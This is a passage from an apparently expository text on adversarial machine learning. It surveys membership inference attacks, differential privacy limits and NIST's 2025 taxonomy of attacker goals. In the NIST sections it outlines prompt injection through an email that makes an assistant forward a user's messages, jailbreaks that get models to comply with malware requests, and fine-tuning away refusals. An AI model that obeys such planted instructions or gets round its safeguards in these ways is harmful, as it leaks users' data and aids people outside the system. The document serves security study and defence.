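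Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests exaggerated the danger in this and other ways. They first repeated the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained much as in the original study, and identified 10.3% of members with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The figure fell to 2.7% with better protection against overfitting, and to 0.5% when the network had also been trained first on a larger public collection. These changes raised the network's accuracy on new photos from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%, so its owner would have good reason to make them anyway.

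Earlier researchers had also usually set the threshold by looking at the target model's own training records, which a real attacker can't do. When Jebreel and colleagues set it with shadow models instead, aiming for a false alarm rate of 0.001% on the better-protected network, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. If one person in a hundred was a member, only about 67% of positive results were correct on average, and this varied widely between models. They conclude that someone identified as a member could plausibly deny it. That is fair if the attacker needs proof, but a person still loses a good deal of privacy when the chance that they were in a cancer study rises from 1% to 67%.

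They also found that the records the attack identifies change considerably when the owner retrains the model. This is a serious problem for an owner who wants a list of the records that need protection. It matters less to an attacker, who faces only the one model in use.

### Queries and shadow models

LiRA needs very few queries. On CIFAR-10, it found 5.6% of members with one query per photo, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Adding a query with the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and slightly shifted versions raised it to 8.4%, but 162 versions did no better. The extra queries help because the network had also trained on mirrored and shifted photos. Most of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the randomness of training, which more queries can't reduce.

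Most of the attacker's work is training the shadow models. Each took about six minutes to train, so 256 would take about a day on one machine, but the attacker can reuse them to test every photo in the collection. Using more than 64 models helped little.

If the service returns only labels, a single ordinary query is nearly useless. The simplest attack takes every correctly labelled record for a member, and its average accuracy is

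$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

For a model that is 100% accurate on training records and 60% accurate on new ones, this gives 70%. But the false-alarm rate is 60%, because the attack flags every non-member that the model labels correctly.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues extracted more information from the labels by measuring how much they had to change a record before its label changed. Records the model trained on tend to keep the correct label through larger changes. With about 2,500 queries per record, costing about 25 cents, this attack was as accurate on average as one that used scores. With fewer than 300 queries, they did better by adding random noise to the record many times and counting how often the label stayed the same. The MemGuard defence, which distorts the scores but leaves the labels unchanged, made the score-based attack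 no better than guessing but had no effect on these label-based attacks.

*You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces nearly all these queries with computation. The attacker trains 16 shadow models without the photo in question and 16 with it, then searches for an altered version of the photo that the first group mislabels and the second group labels correctly. The attacker sends only this version to the target model. If the target labels it correctly, the original was probably in the training data. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,500 photos, this attack was right 81.7% of the time. The attack that measures changes was about as accurate but took over 20,000 queries in the paper's implementation. The simplest label-only attack was right 67.9% of the time.

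But the attacker has to train 16 new models for every photo. A version that needs less computation uses only the models trained without the photo and keeps the altered photo close to the original. It was right 79.2% of the time.

| Attack | Answers needed | Queries per record | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | Scores | 1 | 10 to 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | Scores | 1 to 18 | 64 to 256 |
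| Is the label correct? | Labels | 1 | None |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues | Labels | About 2,500 | At least 1, to set the threshold |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | 1 | 16, plus 16 more for each record |
| Wu and colleagues, cheaper version | Labels | 1 | 16 |

To test 1,000 people, an attacker would need 2.5 million queries with the method of Choquette-Choo and colleagues. The first method of Wu and colleagues would take 1,000 queries and over 16,000 shadow models, and a version that needs less computation would take 1,000 queries and 16 models. The attacker trains the shadow models on their own computers, where the provider can't see them, so using shadow models in place of queries helps the attacker avoid being noticed and saves money on queries.

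Most of these label-only results are average accuracies, with that measure's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues say that measuring success at low false-alarm rates doesn't apply to their attack, because a single label leaves no threshold to adjust. But their own experiments show that an attacker can make the attack more precise, while missing more members, by giving more weight in the search to the models trained without the photo. Each of their tests also used only 250 non-members, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *OSLO* (2024) reports results at that rate for another attack that needs one query and one label. On a CIFAR-100 network, the attack found at least 22 times as many members as earlier label-only attacks did at the same rate.

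### Strong attacks on language models

Training a hundred shadow copies of a large language model was too expensive for most researchers, and attacks without shadow models often did no better than guessing. It was therefore unclear whether language models leaked little about their training data or the attacks were too weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

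They used LiRA with 128 shadow models and reported the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 50% for guessing. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, this chance was between 55% and 70%. The largest model was among the hardest to attack, at 55%. More passes made the attack easier, and for a model with 140 million parameters the chance rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten.

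This chance is also an average, so the attack could still identify a few texts with near certainty. Hayes and colleagues scored about 14 million texts, half of them members, for the 140-million-parameter model. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. That is clearly better than guessing, but an indiscriminate attacker who published the list would still be wrong about more than a quarter of it. For many individual texts, the result also depended on the random order of the training data, which makes a targeted attack unreliable.

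An outsider could hardly do as well against a commercial model, because training 128 comparable models would cost far more than the answer is worth to almost anyone. But these results are for models trained on web text in a single pass. They are weak evidence about the risk when a hospital trains a model on a few thousand patient records in many passes.

### Differential privacy as a limit on the attack

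The defences so far make known attacks weaker, but differential privacy limits every possible attack. Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, $D$ a set of records that includes the neighbour's, and $D'$ the same set without it. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

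Now let $S$ contain all the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that the neighbour's record was in the training data. The left-hand side is then the rate of true detections, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. So

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker can detect a member at most about 0.27% of the time. This limit holds for every record, however unusual, so it protects the chosen victim of a targeted attack as much as the average person. The guarantee is much weaker for someone with ten records in the data, because it covers only one record at a time.

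Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of this protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack could in principle be right 73% of the time, by finding 73% of members and wrongly flagging 27% of non-members. LiRA was right only 63.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it found 8.4% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 30 times what differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow at that rate. Researchers also use the formula in reverse to test privacy claims. LiRA's result means that $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least about 84, so the owner of such a network couldn't truthfully claim an $\varepsilon$ below 4.4.

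To train a neural network this way, the owner usually limits how much each record can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. The guarantee covers the finished weights and therefore every answer the model computes from them. The limit of 0.27% holds even if an attacker sends a million queries or steals the whole model.

The number of queries does matter if the owner trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer instead. Someone who sends the same record again and again can average the noise away. If each answer is $\varepsilon_0$-differentially private, $q$ answers together are only guaranteed to be $q\varepsilon_0$-differentially private. A sharper calculation, which accepts a small $\delta$, gives

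$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2q\ln(1/\delta)} + q\,\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1).$$

The table shows how the limit on true detections rises with the number of queries if $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$ and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

| Queries | Limit, simple sum | Limit, sharper calculation with $\delta = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| 500 | 15% | 0.31% |
| 2,500 | none | 1.4% |
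| 20,000 | none | none |

An owner who relies on noisy answers therefore has to stop answering at some point. The limit has to cover all customers together, because an attacker can open several accounts and combine the answers.

Training with differential privacy can also lower accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that networks trained this way on 2,500 photos were as accurate as unprotected ones only if $\varepsilon$ was above 100, which guarantees practically nothing. Yet weak noise may protect better than can be proved. Carlini and colleagues found that very little noise reduced their attack to guessing, although the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ was very large and accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points. A stronger attack might still succeed, since so weak a guarantee doesn't rule it out. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got the best balance of privacy and accuracy by training a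 network on other photos first and using differential privacy only when they adapted it to the private ones.

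## How the US standards institute classifies these goals in 2025

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification of attacks, numbered NIST AI 100-2 and titled *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. It is meant to give companies, suppliers and auditors shared terms for tasks such as listing the risks to a fraud detector. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the March 2025 edition, which is voluntary. It gives each kind of attack a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. In his slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) expects the numbers to help companies build products that check compliance.

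The 2025 edition is still the latest final version, but NIST released a draft of its successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft still classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on these systems and replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

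### The three basic goals

Vassilev and colleagues deal separately with predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and generative AI, which produces text or images. For predictive AI they define three goals:

- An *availability breakdown* disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's services.
- An *integrity violation* forces the system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce predictions that serve the attacker.
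- A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted or proprietary information, such as details of the training data, the weights or the model's architecture.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues linked integrity to false negatives and availability to denial of service, usually through false positives. Neither kind of error appears in the NIST definitions. Because access must be "timely", an attack that only slows a system down counts as an availability breakdown, and NIST includes sponge examples under the name energy-latency attacks. But according to its glossary, these attacks also raise energy use and hardware temperature, which by themselves don't deny anyone access.

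The integrity definition also covers many false positives. A shopkeeper who gets a competitor's incoming orders sent to the spam folder makes the filter produce the output the shopkeeper wants, and also denies the competitor reliable access to mail. This attack meets both the integrity and availability definitions, whereas under the 2010 scheme it would have counted only as an availability attack.

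The 2010 scheme did not include privacy. NIST's definition of privacy violations covers reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and *property inference*, in which the attacker learns a general fact about the training data. For example, a bank might work out from a rival's credit model what share of the rival's customers are under 30, without learning anything about any particular customer.

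The table compares how the two schemes classify six attacks.

| Attack | 2010 definitions | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording spam to get it past a filter | Integrity | Integrity |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Availability | Availability |
| Poisoning a filter to block one rival's bid | Availability | Integrity, as targeted poisoning |
| Poisoning a factory's intrusion detector so that it misses real attacks | Integrity | Availability |
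| Slowing a service with sponge examples | Availability | Availability |
| Copying a model through its answers | None | Privacy |

### Attacks with more than one goal

NIST's figure shows the three goals for predictive AI as separate circles, but two kinds of attack appear in both the availability and the integrity circles. They are clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples have correct labels, and model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. Model poisoning is especially dangerous in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. An attacker who controls a large share of the participants can make the model worse for everyone, while one who controls fewer can make it mislabel a few chosen inputs.

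The circles separate attackers' goals, and one method can serve several of them, as Vassilev and colleagues note about their figure for generative AI. In the index for those systems, prompt injection, in which the attacker mixes their own instructions into the text that a model receives, appears under every goal.

NIST numbers these overlapping attacks inconsistently. Clean-label poisoning is NISTAML.012 under both goals, so an incident report that gives only that number doesn't show whether the model became useless or mislabelled one file. Model poisoning has one number under availability, another under integrity and a third under "supply chain attacks". The index lists supply chain attacks alongside the goals, although a supply chain is a way into a system, not an attacker's goal. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the page that contains the index for predictive AI, so anyone citing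 the numbers should check for corrections.

The classification of targeted poisoning is a bigger problem. Vassilev and colleagues treat poisoning that makes a model worse on all inputs as an attack on availability, and poisoning that changes its answer on a few chosen inputs as an attack on integrity. This combines how many inputs attackers care about with what harm they want to do, two questions that the Berkeley researchers had kept separate.

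NIST's classification therefore has no obvious category for a targeted availability attack through training data. The focused attack on SpamBayes changes the label of one chosen message, the rival's bid, so it meets NIST's definition of targeted poisoning and counts as an integrity violation. But the harm is that the customer doesn't get a message they wanted.

The factory example has the opposite problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors trained on data from a running plant. An attacker imitates faulty sensor signals during training so that the detector later misses real attacks. They classify this as availability poisoning, although the operators can still use the detector and its errors are false negatives, which help an intruder.

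The grouping is practical because people choosing defences need to know which kind of poisoning they face. Poisoning that affects all inputs usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy, while targeted poisoning is, in NIST's words, "notoriously challenging" to defend against. For assessing who would be harmed, though, it would be better to keep the two questions separate.

### "Privacy" and "confidentiality"

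Security engineers traditionally speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common term in cybersecurity, but they use "privacy" because researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use it for both attacks on the secrecy of a model and leaks of training data through the model's answers. They divide privacy attacks into *data privacy attacks* and *model privacy attacks*.

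They also point out that a company can keep its data confidential during training, for example with encryption, and still produce a model that leaks the data to anyone who sends it the right queries. That seems a better reason to avoid the term "confidentiality", since an engineer may take it to mean that encryption and access controls are enough.

The term "privacy" can also mislead. Differential privacy doesn't protect a model from being copied, and Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which it failed to stop property inference. A company that has bought "privacy protection" may still have its model's weights stolen. The narrower terms are more useful than either of the broad ones because they specify what the company is protecting.

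For generative AI, NIST extends privacy compromise to information that the model can access while it is running. For example, an attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and an assistant that reads the email forwards the user's other messages to the attacker. The stolen messages were never training data. A security engineer would call this a breach of confidentiality, an older term that fits this case well.

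### Misuse as a fourth goal

Vassilev and colleagues add a further goal, *misuse enablement*, for generative AI only. An attacker with this goal bypasses technical restrictions the owner has placed on a system, such as those meant to stop it from producing output that could harm others. They explain that developers added such restrictions as models became more capable, and attackers then began to target them. A spam filter only returns a label, so its owner has little output to restrict.

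Misuse fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation. For example, a *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, such as requests for malware. The model then fails at its intended task and gives the attacker what they want. If a separate guard model checks requests first, the jailbreak also has to cause a false negative in the guard. The same prompt would then be an integrity violation against the guard and misuse of the system behind it.

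Vassilev and colleagues don't fully separate the two goals either. Their glossary defines a jailbreak as something the system's main user does to get around restrictions, but they also list jailbreaking among the techniques for integrity attacks that a third party carries out through planted documents.

One argument for treating misuse as a separate goal is that it harms different people. When an attacker plants instructions in a web page, the user may get a false summary or a link to a fake login page. In a case of misuse, the user is the attacker and wants the answer, and the victims are people outside the system. The answer may also be correct, as with accurate instructions for making a weapon. Such a case falls outside the narrower definition of integrity violations in Vassilev's slides, which covers only attacks that cause incorrect output.

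Someone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, which NIST calls *fine-tuning circumvention*. This kind of misuse doesn't depend on a filter making a mistake. It changes only the attacker's own copy, so the developer's service keeps working as before.

Perhaps the best reason to keep both terms, integrity violation and misuse, is that success is measured differently for each. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that makes the answer begin with a word like "Sure", because this suggests that the model is complying. If the instructions that follow are useless, the attacker has got past the refusal but gained nothing. Integrity violations can be measured by counting the harmful requests that a safeguard accepts, but to measure misuse, someone has to judge whether the answers would help a person do harm.

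NIST uses "misuse" more broadly elsewhere. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cybersecurity attacks on these systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Someone who uses a model to write a fraudulent letter is misusing it in the everyday sense, even if the model has no restriction to get around.

### Denial of service and model theft in two other schemes

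MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts techniques by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage of an attack. Denial of service belongs to the last stage, "impact". Copying a model through its prediction service belongs to "exfiltration", together with membership inference and model inversion. Like NIST, ATLAS therefore groups model theft with attacks on the privacy of training data, but under a heading that fits both. It also lists theft of intellectual property as a harm under "impact".

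The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. An earlier version had separate entries for denial of service and model theft. The 2025 edition puts both under "unbounded consumption", because both can happen when an application lets people use the model too freely.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Denial of service | Copying a model through queries |
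|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | The attacker's goal | Availability | Privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | The purpose of each step | Impact | Exfiltration |
| OWASP, 2025 | The risk to the application | Unbounded consumption | Unbounded consumption |

OWASP's grouping is convenient for developers setting usage limits, since one limit can help against both. Such limits work less well against attackers who need few queries or spread them out. Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models with an average of 41 queries, which no reasonable limit would prevent.

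### What real attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024. Evidence about real attackers is much scarcer. They describe three poisoning incidents outside the laboratory:

- Attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to mislead its spam filter, so that their later malicious mail would get through. Their goal was an integrity violation.
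- Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to a platform that shares viruses. This caused the VirusTotal scanning service to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues don't specify whether the aim was to get the ransomware past scanners or to have harmless files flagged.
- In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within about a day. Everyone lost access to the chatbot, but this doesn't mean that the users had wanted that.

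*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is more sceptical about such cases. It reviews reports of "real-world" attacks, mostly from ATLAS, and examines whether each attack would have achieved anything a real attacker wants and whether ordinary security measures would have stopped it. In some cases the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose. The review found no examples of poisoning by attackers without inside knowledge of the system. This seems inconsistent with the Gmail case, since spammers presumably didn't know how Google's filter worked. The difference may be due to how much documentation each source requires.

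*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, most of whom lacked the understanding needed to secure their systems. The interviews produced evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use. A fraudster normally wants a system to accept something it should reject, which is an integrity violation. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and found that both evasion and poisoning occur in practice. Evasion is an attack on integrity, but poisoning can serve either integrity or availability violations, so a count of poisoning incidents doesn't show which of the two the attackers wanted.

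Integrity violations seem to be the most common goal in these accounts, but they are easier to notice than privacy violations. A fraudulent payment eventually shows up in a company's books, whereas a membership test may take only one query. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), 22 of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and most security engineers couldn't detect attacks on them. Such organisations could hardly report how often someone had tried to extract their data. The three studies of practitioners also predate the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, which count as privacy compromises under NIST's definition if the model's answers reveal proprietary information about it.
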